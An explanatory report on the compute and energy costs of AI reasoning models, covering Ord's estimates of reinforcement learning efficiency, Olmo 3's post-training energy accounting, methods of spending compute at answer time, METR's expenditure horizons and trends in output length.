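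These results complicate proposals to slow AI development by limiting how far developers can lower pretraining loss. Kaplan warns that such a limit would give companies more reason to expand reinforcement learning, which could be riskier. The limit would also do little to restrain electricity use, since developers could move chips no longer needed for pretraining to reinforcement learning.

### Ord's estimate of 10,000 times

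Ord accepts that reinforcement learning has made models much more capable, but he argues that it uses compute very inefficiently. He estimates that 10,000 times more reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as 100 times more compute at answer time.

The estimate comes from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. Both show accuracy on AIME problems, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used to answer. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but the scales are logarithmic and each covers about a hundredfold range. Over that range, more compute at answer time raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The reinforcement learning line is about half as steep, so the same improvement takes four tenfold increases in compute (10,000×) instead of two (100×).

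The rounding matters on a logarithmic scale. If scores rise by exactly 33 points for each hundredfold increase in compute, a 60-point rise would take about 4,000 times as much compute.

Ord checked the estimate against a graph from the launch of o3, in which a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 26% to 88%. He also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had ten times as much reinforcement learning. This fits his rule that ten times more training is worth about three times more tokens. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 was similar, but that supports the rule only if GPT-5 had another tenfold increase, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether it did.

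A plausible reason for such poor returns is that an RLVR attempt of many thousands of tokens may produce only a single mark of right or wrong, whereas in pretraining the model learns from every token. Ord estimates that RLVR yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

He then applies the estimate to the jump from one GPT generation to the next, which used to take about 100 times more pretraining compute. Matching that jump would take roughly 1,000 times more compute at answer time, or a million times more compute for reinforcement learning. He calculates that scaling up Grok 4's reinforcement learning this much would mean replacing every chip xAI used with five datacentres the size of xAI's, and would use five years of the world's electricity. He concludes that developers will have to rely mostly on longer answers, which add to the cost of every use.

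In his reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain agrees that when a model can already solve a task by thinking for longer, doing so often seems to use compute more efficiently than extra training. But he thinks the evidence for the 10,000× figure is thin, because it relies on the slopes of a few points on graphs with unlabelled axes.

Denain also argues that the methods have improved. OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning when it was a small part of the cost of o1 and o3. Since then, developers have found better algorithms and built more varied tasks. He cites experiments by Khatri and colleagues in which the best recipe improved more than twice as steeply as DeepSeek's earlier method, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. Reinforcement learning can also make a model capable of tasks that no amount of thinking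 time would have let it do before, so for those tasks there is no exchange rate between training and thinking time.

If better methods doubled the slope in Ord's result, the improvement that took 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute would take only 100 times more, the same increase needed at answer time. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the slope at frontier scale has changed that much, or whether OpenAI's early method was as inefficient as DeepSeek's. The S-shaped curve also makes any fixed ratio unreliable, because the return on extra compute depends on how close the model is to its performance ceiling.

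Ord's arithmetic showing that the advantage of a small base shrinks is much firmer than the 10,000× figure, because it holds whatever the slope. His conclusion that longer answers were the main option left now looks weaker, because he assumed that pretraining had stalled. Within a few months, OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling faster than at any time since GPT-3.5.

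## The energy cost of post-training a reasoning model

The most detailed public figures on the energy used to train a model to reason come from Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Morrison and colleagues found that turning its 32-billion-parameter base model into a reasoning model took 98,464 kWh of datacentre energy, about as much electricity as nine American homes use in a year. Turning the same base model into an ordinary instruction-following model took 5,659 kWh. Other researchers now cite this 17-to-1 ratio as evidence of how much energy reinforcement learning uses, but the ratio depends heavily on which stages are counted and how long the developer keeps training.

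### What the study counted

Every Olmo 3 model went through the same early stages: pretraining on about 6 trillion tokens, mid-training on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve skills such as mathematics and coding, and a stage that prepared the model for long texts. The developers then fine-tuned the model on examples of written-out reasoning. They included the instruction models because this improved their mathematics and code without making their answers longer.

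The two versions were then trained separately. The reasoning model went through preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and then RLVR. The instruction model was first fine-tuned briefly on direct answers, then went through its own preference training and RLVR.

All this training ran on H100s in Texas. Morrison and colleagues logged the chips' power draw more than once a second. With the overhead factors given earlier (1.74 × 1.2 = 2.088), a chip drawing 600 watts counts as 1.25 kilowatts. A fixed multiplier probably underestimates the power used by servers whose chips are idle, because the servers' fans and CPUs keep running.

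The count covers the final training runs, development and the generation of synthetic data, but not the use of the finished models. It also lists no energy for work done on other companies' computers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on the models, mentions that Amazon's cloud service tested the code the models wrote and that OpenAI's models helped produce some of the training material.

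### Where the factor of 17 comes from

The table shows the energy used after the two 32-billion-parameter models separated.

| Stage | Reasoning model (kWh) | Instruction model (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on direct answers | – | 875 |
| Preference training | 499 | 441 |
| RLVR: updating the model | 12,148 | 768 |
| RLVR: writing the attempts | 85,817 | 3,575 |
| Total | 98,464 | 5,659 |

Reinforcement learning accounts for nearly all of the difference. The table leaves out the fine-tuning that both models shared, which took 24,864 kWh. Adding it to both columns gives 123,328 and 30,523 kWh, and the ratio falls from 17 to 4. The lower ratio compares all of post-training, but the higher one is right for a developer who has finished the shared stages and is deciding which version to make.

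The ratio also depends on how long the developer continues reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues report that this stage took about five days for the first version of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. They later continued the run for another 21 days on 224 chips to produce an improved version, Olmo 3.1 Think. The energy study counts 95,900 chip-hours, or about 18 days on 224 chips, so it probably includes much of the extension, but it does not specify which version it covers. At the same power levels, five days of training would give a ratio of about 5, and the full 26 days would give about 25. The extra training raised the model's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from 47.6 to 68.1.

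For the 7-billion-parameter pair, the reasoning model reportedly used 8,524 kWh, only 1.8 times the instruction model's 4,646 kWh. This ratio may be too low. Morrison and colleagues list 4,880 chip-hours for updating the reasoning model and the same number for writing its attempts, but Ettinger and colleagues report that 16 chips did the updating and 56 did the writing. If the updating figure is correct, the run lasted almost 13 days and the writing took about 17,000 chip-hours. The reasoning model would then have used about 24,000 kWh, roughly five times as much as the instruction model.

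Reasoning models therefore took more energy to post-train at both sizes, but no single multiple applies to them all.

### Why writing the attempts takes so much energy

The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, with a limit of 32,768. Over the whole run, it trained on about 18.7 billion tokens it had generated, 33 times as many as the instruction model. Reinforcement learning took less energy per thousand tokens for the reasoning model (about 5.2 watt-hours) than for the instruction model (7.7), but more energy in total because the reasoning model generated so many more tokens.

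Of its 224 chips, 160 generated attempts and 64 updated the model. In a typical run, each step took about 1,000 seconds, the time needed to generate the attempts. The update took only 125 seconds, and the chips that performed it were idle about 75% of the time. On average, they drew 130–220 watts each, compared with about 600 for the chips generating attempts.

By these figures, writing attempts took 87% of the energy used to post-train the reasoning model after the shared stages. That share is partly an estimate, because the energy listed for writing does not appear to come directly from power readings. For all four models, it equals the chip-hours multiplied by a flat 600 watts and the overhead. But the exact wattage does not change the conclusion much. If the writing chips drew only 450 watts, writing would still take 84% of the energy, and the ratio between the two models would be 16.

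Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter base model used 1.42 GWh for 5.5 trillion tokens, or 0.26 watt-hours per thousand tokens. Reinforcement learning used 20 times as much energy per token, although by the counting rules it needs only a third more FLOP per token (8N instead of 6N).

The gap is largely due to low utilisation. The chips that generated the tokens could have done about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP in the time they ran, but generating 18.7 billion tokens takes only 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.5% as much. The second figure leaves out attention and any attempts the software discarded because all attempts at the same problem got the same score. Still, utilisation was clearly far below the rough 10% used earlier for inference. In a small benchmark on older chips, Ettinger and colleagues measured utilisation of about 1%.

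That 1% was up from 0.3% at the start of the same benchmark. Waiting for the longest attempt in each batch would have wasted up to 54% of the computation, so the software now starts a new attempt as soon as one finishes. It also updates the model on the writing chips during an attempt, as in the method that Khatri and colleagues describe. With these and other changes, repeating the 7-billion-parameter reasoning run took six days instead of 15. Ettinger and colleagues still think that the larger model's updating chips were poorly configured.

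Slowing the chips down can also save energy. In *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026) of NVIDIA note that chips normally run near their top clock speed even while they wait for data or for other chips. They lowered the clock speeds during reinforcement learning and cut chip energy per training token by up to 28.2%, while slowing training by less than 2%. A controller that chose the speeds automatically during training saved up to 16.9%. The largest savings came from setups with about four times as many chips updating the model as writing responses. Olmo 3 had more chips writing than updating, and most of its energy went to chips that were busy writing, so it might have saved less.

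### The rest of the project

Post-training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 6.5% as much energy as making its base model, and less than 1% of the 12.3 GWh the project used. Most of the project's energy went into work before the final runs. The table gives energy figures calculated from the carbon emissions reported in the study, using its rate of 0.332 kg of CO2 per kWh.

| Part of the project | Chip-hours | Datacentre energy |
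|---|---|---|
| Final training runs, all models | 1.49 million | 1.9 GWh |
| Development | 6.85 million | 8.3 GWh |
| Synthetic data generation | 4.87 million (different chips) | 2.0 GWh |

Excluding data generation, development took 82.2% of the chip-hours. Its share was lowest in pretraining, at 68.5%, because the final pretraining runs were so large. In every later stage it was above 91%. For example, the developers fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model on reasoning four times, with different learning rates, and merged two of the results. The study counts only those two as final runs, so the others count as development.

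Frontier, an American government supercomputer with AMD chips, generated the synthetic examples for fine-tuning and preference training. It also tested which reinforcement learning problems were too easy to be useful. This preparation for post-training took about 20 times as much energy as the reasoning model's 98,464 kWh. The energy figure for Frontier is also an estimate, because Morrison and colleagues assumed that each half of a chip drew 200 watts.

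Post-training therefore used much more energy than its final runs alone. If development runs drew as much power per chip-hour as final runs of the same kind, post-training experiments used about 1.7 GWh. Adding synthetic data generation and the final runs brings the post-training total to 3.8 GWh, or 31% of the project's energy use.

*A Full Accounting of Models’ GPU Use*, a summary of the study from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts reinforcement learning at 3.8% of the project's chip-hours, but that figure includes only the chips that update the model. Including the chips that generate attempts raises the share to 10.7%.

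Development took a smaller share of the energy for the group's earlier models. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, measured the energy used to make models with up to 13 billion parameters, mainly through pretraining. Development took 459 MWh, which was half as much as the 913 MWh for final training and a third of the total. The 2026 study instead describes this as a development share of about 50%. Development's share of the total was 81% for Olmo 3, so the increase was larger than the 2026 study states.

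Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of stages, since each stage needs its own experiments. Their result agrees with Denain and Wu's spending estimates for three AI companies.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open model from a Swiss project, puts the energy for the model's main training runs at 1.1 GWh, based on about 2 million chip-hours at an assumed 560 watts. The whole project received 9 million chip-hours, so about 78% went to other work. The 1.1 GWh leaves out post-training, evaluation and experiments, and therefore most of the project's energy use. It also excludes datacentre overhead.

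### Estimates for other models

DeepSeek published chip-hours for R1 but not energy use. The earlier estimate of about 0.2 GWh (200,000 kWh) for R1's post-training also includes a separate model, R1-Zero. R1 alone took 46,000 chip-hours. If each chip drew 600 watts, like Olmo's writing chips, and the overhead multiplier was also the same (2.088), R1's post-training used about 58,000 kWh (46,000 × 0.6 kW × 2.088).

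Olmo's 98,464 kWh falls between these two figures, although R1 is a much larger model. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a test of AI research tools, quotes DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million chip-hours for training V3, R1's starting point. R1's post-training therefore added 5.3% to V3's chip-hours if R1-Zero is included, or 1.6% if it is not. The equivalent figure for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo is 8.6%.

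Developers who start from someone else's base model divide their compute very differently. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes two reasoning models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. RLVR took 1,697 chip-hours, compared with 327 for all other training, and failed attempts at RLVR took another 775. Writing the rollouts took 81% of each step for the smaller model and 87% for the larger one, even though the larger model's rollouts averaged only about 3,700 tokens. A few rollouts ran to the limit of 16,384 tokens and delayed the rest. The paper gives no energy figures, but it supports the finding from Olmo that writing rollouts takes most of the time in this kind of training.

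### What carries over to frontier models

The finding most likely to hold for frontier models is that models use more energy generating attempts than learning from them. This follows from models generating text one token at a time, and it appears in models from different developers. Morrison and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to take a growing share of compute as models reason for longer and use more tools.

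The 6.5% share will not apply to a developer that uses far more reinforcement learning. xAI's chart for Grok 4 shows about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, but the energy this implies depends on how the chart measures compute. If it counts chip-hours, reinforcement learning probably used somewhat less energy than pretraining. Olmo's chips each averaged 1.02 kWh of datacentre energy per hour in reinforcement learning, compared with 1.35 kWh in pretraining, because many were waiting during reinforcement learning. At the lower rate, half of Grok 4's estimated 246 million chip-hours would use about 125 GWh, nearly 1,300 times as much as for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo reasoning model.

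If the chart measures FLOP, reinforcement learning could have used several times as much energy as pretraining. Olmo's reinforcement learning used about 0.45% as many FLOP as its pretraining but 7% as much energy, or 15 times as much energy per FLOP. DeepSeek's figures for R1-Zero imply a similar gap, with roughly ten times as much chip time per FLOP. The earlier estimate of 1.75 times, which assumed 10% utilisation for inference, therefore looks too low for the models with published data. Large companies have strong financial reasons to use their chips more efficiently, and they can run more attempts at once on each chip, but none has published its utilisation.

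Few developers publish any energy figures, and those who do usually cover only the final runs. In its reports on the Llama models, Meta assumed that the chips ran at full power throughout, while Google gave a single emissions total for pretraining its Gemma models. Morrison and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers of proprietary models do not usually document energy use. They knew of no detailed breakdown of post-training energy for any model before Olmo 3.

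They ask developers to report the energy used in each stage or, at least, how many times more compute development used than the final runs. For Olmo 3, that number is 4.6. Companies could publish it without revealing the size of their models or how they trained them.

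## How computation at answer time improves answers

Reinforcement learning trains a model to write long chains of reasoning, and the model then writes one for every hard question its users ask. It can also use more compute on a question by attempting it many times, revising its answers, or working through it with tools. All of these methods can raise the share of questions it gets right, but each further gain usually takes several times as much compute as the last.

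### A longer chain of thought

A model does about the same amount of arithmetic for each token, however hard the question is, so it can do only a fixed amount of work if it has to answer immediately. Writing a chain of thought first allows more computation, because the model runs again for each token it writes. Each run can use everything written so far, so the model can split a calculation into steps and go back to check them.

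Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how much models can do without writing any reasoning before they answer. The researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. Without written reasoning, frontier models could handle problems that take a person about three minutes.

Attention makes compute grow a little faster than the length of the chain of thought. A model with a width of 8,000 needs about 14 times as much compute to write 100,000 tokens as to write 10,000.

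### Many attempts

The model can also start again from scratch. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40% for 10 attempts, 92% for 50 and 99% for 100. Compute grows in proportion to the number of attempts, except that the model needs to read the question only once.

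If about five of 100 answers are right, a user still has to find one of the five. Generating many answers therefore helps most when software can recognise a right one, such as when a program has to pass a set of tests or a proof checker can verify each step. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers, a checker scores them and the software returns the highest-scoring one. When no exact check exists, developers can train a second model to estimate which answers are right.

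*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the benefit of repeated attempts depends on the checker. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with automatic tests, an open DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system of the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39.

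On mathematics problems without a checker, most of the benefit of extra attempts disappeared. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters found the right answer at least once for 82.9% of the problems in 100 attempts, and for 98.4% in 10,000. But when a majority vote or a scoring model had to choose the final answer, the share of problems answered correctly rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range, even with the best method.

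Majority voting needs no checker, but it needs answers that software can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It also fails when the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. Taking the majority of 101 attempts raises the chance of a right answer to about 98%. If the model picks the right one only 40% of the time, voting lowers the chance to about 2%.

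OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, includes cases where many attempts at a question helped and cases where they made little difference. On the AIME mathematics competition, a vote among 64 attempts raised o1's score from 74% to 83%, and using a trained scoring model to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, a vote among 64 attempts raised the score only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and the score on the biology questions fell from 69.2% to 68.4%.

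OpenAI also tested a version of o1 on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allows 50 submissions per problem. Choosing the 50 submissions at random would have earned 156 points on average, while choosing them with tests and a scoring model earned 213. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, all graded with the contest's own tests, the same model scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

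### Search and revision

A checker that can score unfinished work lets the software drop bad attempts early. In beam search with 16 attempts, for example, the model writes 16 possible first steps. The software keeps the four highest-scoring ones, the model writes four continuations of each, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete. This takes about as much compute as 16 ordinary attempts, plus the scoring. In lookahead search, the model also writes a few steps ahead before the software scores each step. Looking three steps ahead multiplies the compute by about four.

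In revision, the model reads its earlier answers and writes a better one. Ten rounds take at least ten times the compute of one answer, since the model also has to process what it wrote before.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods on high-school competition mathematics, using a version of Google's PaLM 2. Beam search beat best-of-n when the compute budget was small but often did worse when it was large, and lookahead generally did worse than both. More intensive search found wrong answers that the checker scored highly, including some padded with repetitive steps. During revision, the model changed about 38% of its correct answers to wrong ones, so the researchers used a vote or a checker to pick an answer from the whole series of revisions.

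The best method depended on how difficult the question was. Revision worked best on easy questions, where the first attempt was usually close. Harder questions needed a mixture of revisions and fresh starts, and no method helped much on the hardest fifth. Snell and colleagues needed up to four times less compute than best-of-n when they chose the method according to difficulty. With revisions, 64 attempts could do better than 256 with best-of-n. But they estimated each question's difficulty from 2,048 attempts and left the compute for these out of the comparison, so a practical system would need a way to judge difficulty with much less compute.

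### Agents and teams

As in reinforcement learning, an agent that uses tools has to process everything it reads, which can be far longer than what it writes. *AI traffic is becoming workflow traffic* summarises a January 2026 study by Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, who analysed over 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. They found that prompts had become about four times longer and were growing faster than answers.

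Several agents can divide a task and finish it sooner. Ten agents that each process a million tokens use as much compute as one agent that processes ten million in separate sessions. Communication between agents uses more compute. If every agent reads a report from every other agent, ten agents read 90 reports in total and 100 agents read 9,900. A single coordinator that reads each report once avoids most of that growth.

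| Method | Compute relative to one attempt | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought ten times longer | 10×, or more for very long chains | A model trained to use the extra length |
| Majority vote among k attempts | k× | Comparable answers, with the right one most common |
| Best of n | n×, plus checking | A reliable checker |
| Beam search with n attempts | n×, plus scoring each step | A checker for unfinished work |
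| Lookahead of s steps | n(s + 1)×, plus scoring | The same |
| r rounds of revision | r×, plus rereading | A way to keep correct answers |
| Team of m agents | m×, plus reading each other's messages | A task that can be divided |

A method that uses more compute can still give an answer sooner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* that one long chain of reasoning reached a given accuracy with fewer tokens than a vote among shorter chains, but that the vote could be 1.6 times faster because the shorter chains ran at the same time. A company that wants quick answers may therefore choose the method that uses more compute.

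### The experiments of 2024 and early 2025

Snell and colleagues also asked whether extra compute at answer time could replace a bigger model. They compared their model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered each question once. To make the comparison fair, they gave both the same total compute for training and use. By the 6ND and 2N rules, if the larger model has M times as many parameters, the smaller one can use

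M + 3(M − 1)/R

times its usual compute per answer, where R is the number of tokens the model generates over its lifetime divided by the number it was trained on. With M = 14, the three values of R they tested give:

| Tokens generated per training token (R) | Compute per answer for the smaller model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258× |
| 0.79 | 63× |
| 22 | 16× |

When a smaller model is lightly used, the compute saved in training is enough for hundreds of attempts at each question. With those attempts, it usually did better than the larger model on easy and medium questions, but the larger model did better on hard questions and under heavy use. Popular products move towards heavy use quickly. With ChatGPT's traffic in early 2025, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would pass R = 0.79 in 24 days, although reaching R = 22 would take almost two years.

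The comparison favoured the smaller model in one respect, because Snell and colleagues assumed that the larger model was trained on the same amount of text. Under the Chinchilla rule, some of the extra compute should have gone into more text. They still showed that training compute and answer-time compute are only partly interchangeable. Extra attempts help a model with problems it can sometimes solve, but do little for problems beyond its ability.

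A month later, OpenAI published the o1 chart, in which AIME accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of compute at answer time. Repetition alone had helped its earlier model, GPT-4o, only a little, raising accuracy from 9.3% with one attempt to 13.4% with a vote among 64 attempts. With one attempt, o1 solved 74.4% of the problems. o1's improvement came from training it to make good use of a long chain of thought.

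In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 showed how expensive the approach could become. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports how a preview version did on 100 private puzzles that are easy for people but were very hard for earlier models.

| | 6 attempts per puzzle | 1,024 attempts per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
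| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

In both settings, an attempt averaged about 56,000 tokens, so nearly all the extra compute went into more attempts. Using about 172 times as much compute halved the error rate. ARC Prize paid people about $5 a puzzle. The model's dollar figures are its token counts multiplied by the later price of o3-pro, so they are only a rough guide to what OpenAI spent. OpenAI had trained this version on most of the benchmark's public training puzzles, which may have raised its scores.

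Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues showed in *s1* (January 2025) that a crude version of o1's behaviour was easy to produce. They fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters on only 1,000 worked examples of reasoning, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. Their software could then shorten the model's reasoning by inserting the marker that ends it, or lengthen it by replacing that marker, whenever the model produced it, with the word "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its work.

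The longer reasoning raised the model's AIME score from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems on a 30-problem test, and the improvement levelled off after about six extensions. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) finds that the curve of score against reasoning length rises mostly because cutting the reasoning short lowered the scores at the short end. Adding "Wait" to extend the reasoning had inconsistent effects, with the score rising at the fourth extension and falling at the fifth. The experiment is good evidence that the model needed its usual amount of reasoning, but it only weakly supports the idea that forcing the model to write more would help.

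### Why equal gains take multiplied compute

Scores on real benchmarks rise much more slowly than the formula for repeated attempts suggests. If the DeepSeek model had had a 15.9% chance of fixing each bug in SWE-bench Lite, five attempts would have been enough to fix 56% of them. It needed 250 because its chances varied greatly from bug to bug. It soon fixed the easy ones, and later attempts helped only with the hard ones.

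This leads to logarithmic growth. For example, suppose a test has four equal groups of problems, and a model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt is 1 in 10 in the first group, 1 in 100 in the second, 1 in 1,000 in the third and 1 in 10,000 in the fourth. Suppose also that a perfect checker picks out any right answer.

| Attempts per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 19% |
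| 100 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 91% |

Each tenfold increase makes one more group solvable and, after the first step, adds roughly 25 points. Real tests are less regular, and the curve has to flatten as the score nears 100%. It can flatten much earlier if the model cannot solve the remaining problems. Brown and colleagues gave eight small models from the Pythia family 10,000 attempts at each problem in a competitive programming set, and none of the models solved any.

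The reason one longer chain of thought should follow a similar pattern is less obvious. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives the pattern from a model of reasoning as a partly random walk through a network of skills, in which harder tasks need more successful steps. In this model, accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute for several methods, including long chains and best-of-n. This agrees with o1's chart, but other theories could produce the same relationship.

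### Returns on spending in 2026

METR has compared what agents and people achieve with the same amount of money. Its July 2026 study used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss on eight H100s as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR concluded from interviews and an AI judge's estimates that each further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500.

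METR then had six models try to improve the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds, with up to $10,000 and five days for each. METR defined the expenditure horizon as the budget at which an agent and people make equal progress. The agent is better value than people below that budget and worse value above it.

When METR rechecked the results, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real progress, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and had a horizon of $2,300. Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster.

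The newer models' progress was roughly logarithmic, with a similar gain for each doubling of spending, while people's progress was roughly proportional to spending, so the agents were better value only at small budgets. A better model can achieve more at a given budget, but as long as its progress remains logarithmic, people will be better value at a large enough budget.

The dollar figures depend heavily on how much money people are assumed to need for each 1%. If they needed only $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120. If they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. In most runs, between 70% and 90% of the cost was for chips to carry out experiments rather than for the models' thinking, and METR thinks its agents used those chips inefficiently. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since, so the horizons are out of date as a measure of what agents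 can do.

### When more thinking does not help

Some questions need no reasoning. In Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, reasoning models used hundreds of tokens on average to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?" All the models answered correctly, so the unnecessary reasoning only wasted compute.

Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models trivial counting questions, such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, and added irrelevant statistics or computer code. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no reasoning, but when it reasoned at length, its accuracy fell to 85–90% on questions with statistics and about 80% on questions with code. On questions with five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek-R1 was right about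 70% of the time in its shortest attempts and about 30% in its longest.

In some of these tests, the model's difficulty with a question may have caused the long reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini did better on logic puzzles when the researchers set it to reason for longer. But when they left the length unset, its longer attempts at the same puzzle were less often right. The researchers found no decline on standard arithmetic tests, and they wrote the counting questions to expose this weakness. Their results are a reason to avoid long reasoning on easy questions that contain irrelevant material, but they do not contradict the gains on hard questions.

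Training can also limit how much a model benefits from more tokens. *Budget Internalization* (2026) studies models that went through RLVR with a fixed token limit. They became more accurate within the limit but lost much of their ability to improve with tokens beyond it. Making a trained model continue with "Wait" used more tokens but did not restore that ability.

How much reasoning helps also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* found essentially no improvement from reasoning on about 10% of the benchmarks it examined, including ones for creative writing and for guessing where a photograph was taken. The gains were largest in mathematics and programming, where software can check answers during training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that the faster progress that came with reasoning models also varies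 by task. It appears on three measures concentrated in mathematics and programming, but not on a fourth, which allows only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools.

### How output lengths have changed

Reasoning models write far longer outputs than earlier models. In Epoch AI's benchmark runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking turned off. Turning it on multiplied the output by a further 10 to 20, to 20 to 60 times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

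Later models use fewer tokens to reach the same level of performance. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic also made Claude Sonnet 4 much less wordy than 3.7 Sonnet.

Developers and users have tended to use such savings for harder tasks and more reasoning. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the cost of running some benchmarks stayed flat or rose even though each token became cheaper, because the models tested were larger and wrote more. Agents can also keep working for as long as someone pays. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling about every month. That would be a 4,000-fold increase in a year,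 so the pace can't last long, but it shows that demand can quickly grow by more than a ninefold saving in tokens would offset.

### How much of the gain comes from longer answers

A reasoning model has had more training than its predecessor and writes much more when it answers. Only the extra writing increases the energy needed for each use. General trends cannot show how much each change improved the answers, because heavier reinforcement learning and longer reasoning arrived within a few months of each other.

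Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI tried to separate them by expressing each gain as an equivalent increase in pretraining compute. They fitted a curve of benchmark scores against pretraining compute for earlier models, then used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would have needed to match the reasoning model. The estimate was around ten times as much for both OpenAI's and Anthropic's early reasoning models, with wide uncertainty.

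To divide up this gain, they compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first with extended thinking off and then on. About half of the gain appeared with thinking off, and they attributed that half to training. On a logarithmic scale, half of a tenfold gain is a factor of about 3.2, so training and longer thinking would each have contributed that much. But even with thinking off, 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, so part of the half credited to training came from longer answers.

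In October 2025, Ord used the same data to correct for this. He plotted 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic scale, and drew a line through them. He then compared 3.5 Sonnet's score with the line at the same number of tokens. The gap is what training added at equal length, and the rest of the improvement came with longer answers.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain with longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
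|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord's method deals with the main flaw in Ho and Berg's, and his conclusion that most of the gain came with longer answers is more convincing for this pair of models. But the two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because Ho and Berg measured gains in equivalent compute and Ord measured them in percentage points. His straight line also can't be accurate near 0% or 100%, though he found curved lines gave a similar result.

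Both estimates assume that 3.7 Sonnet is 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Anthropic described 3.7 Sonnet, when used without extended thinking, as an upgraded version of 3.5, but has not confirmed that the two share a base model. Ord argues that any other improvements would strengthen his case, since they would account for some of the gain at equal length and leave even less of it to attribute to reinforcement learning. But a better base model might also have made long reasoning more productive, in which case some of the gain he credits to longer answers came from pretraining. Both estimates also cover only one company's first reasoning model, from early 2025.

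The shares are also a poor guide to what would have happened without the training. Ord accepts that reinforcement learning made the long answers useful, and GPT-4o gained only four points from 64 votes, which suggests that an ordinary model cannot get the same improvement just by using more compute. On the two mathematics tests, 3.7 Sonnet would probably have lost most of its gain if either the training or the long answers had been missing.

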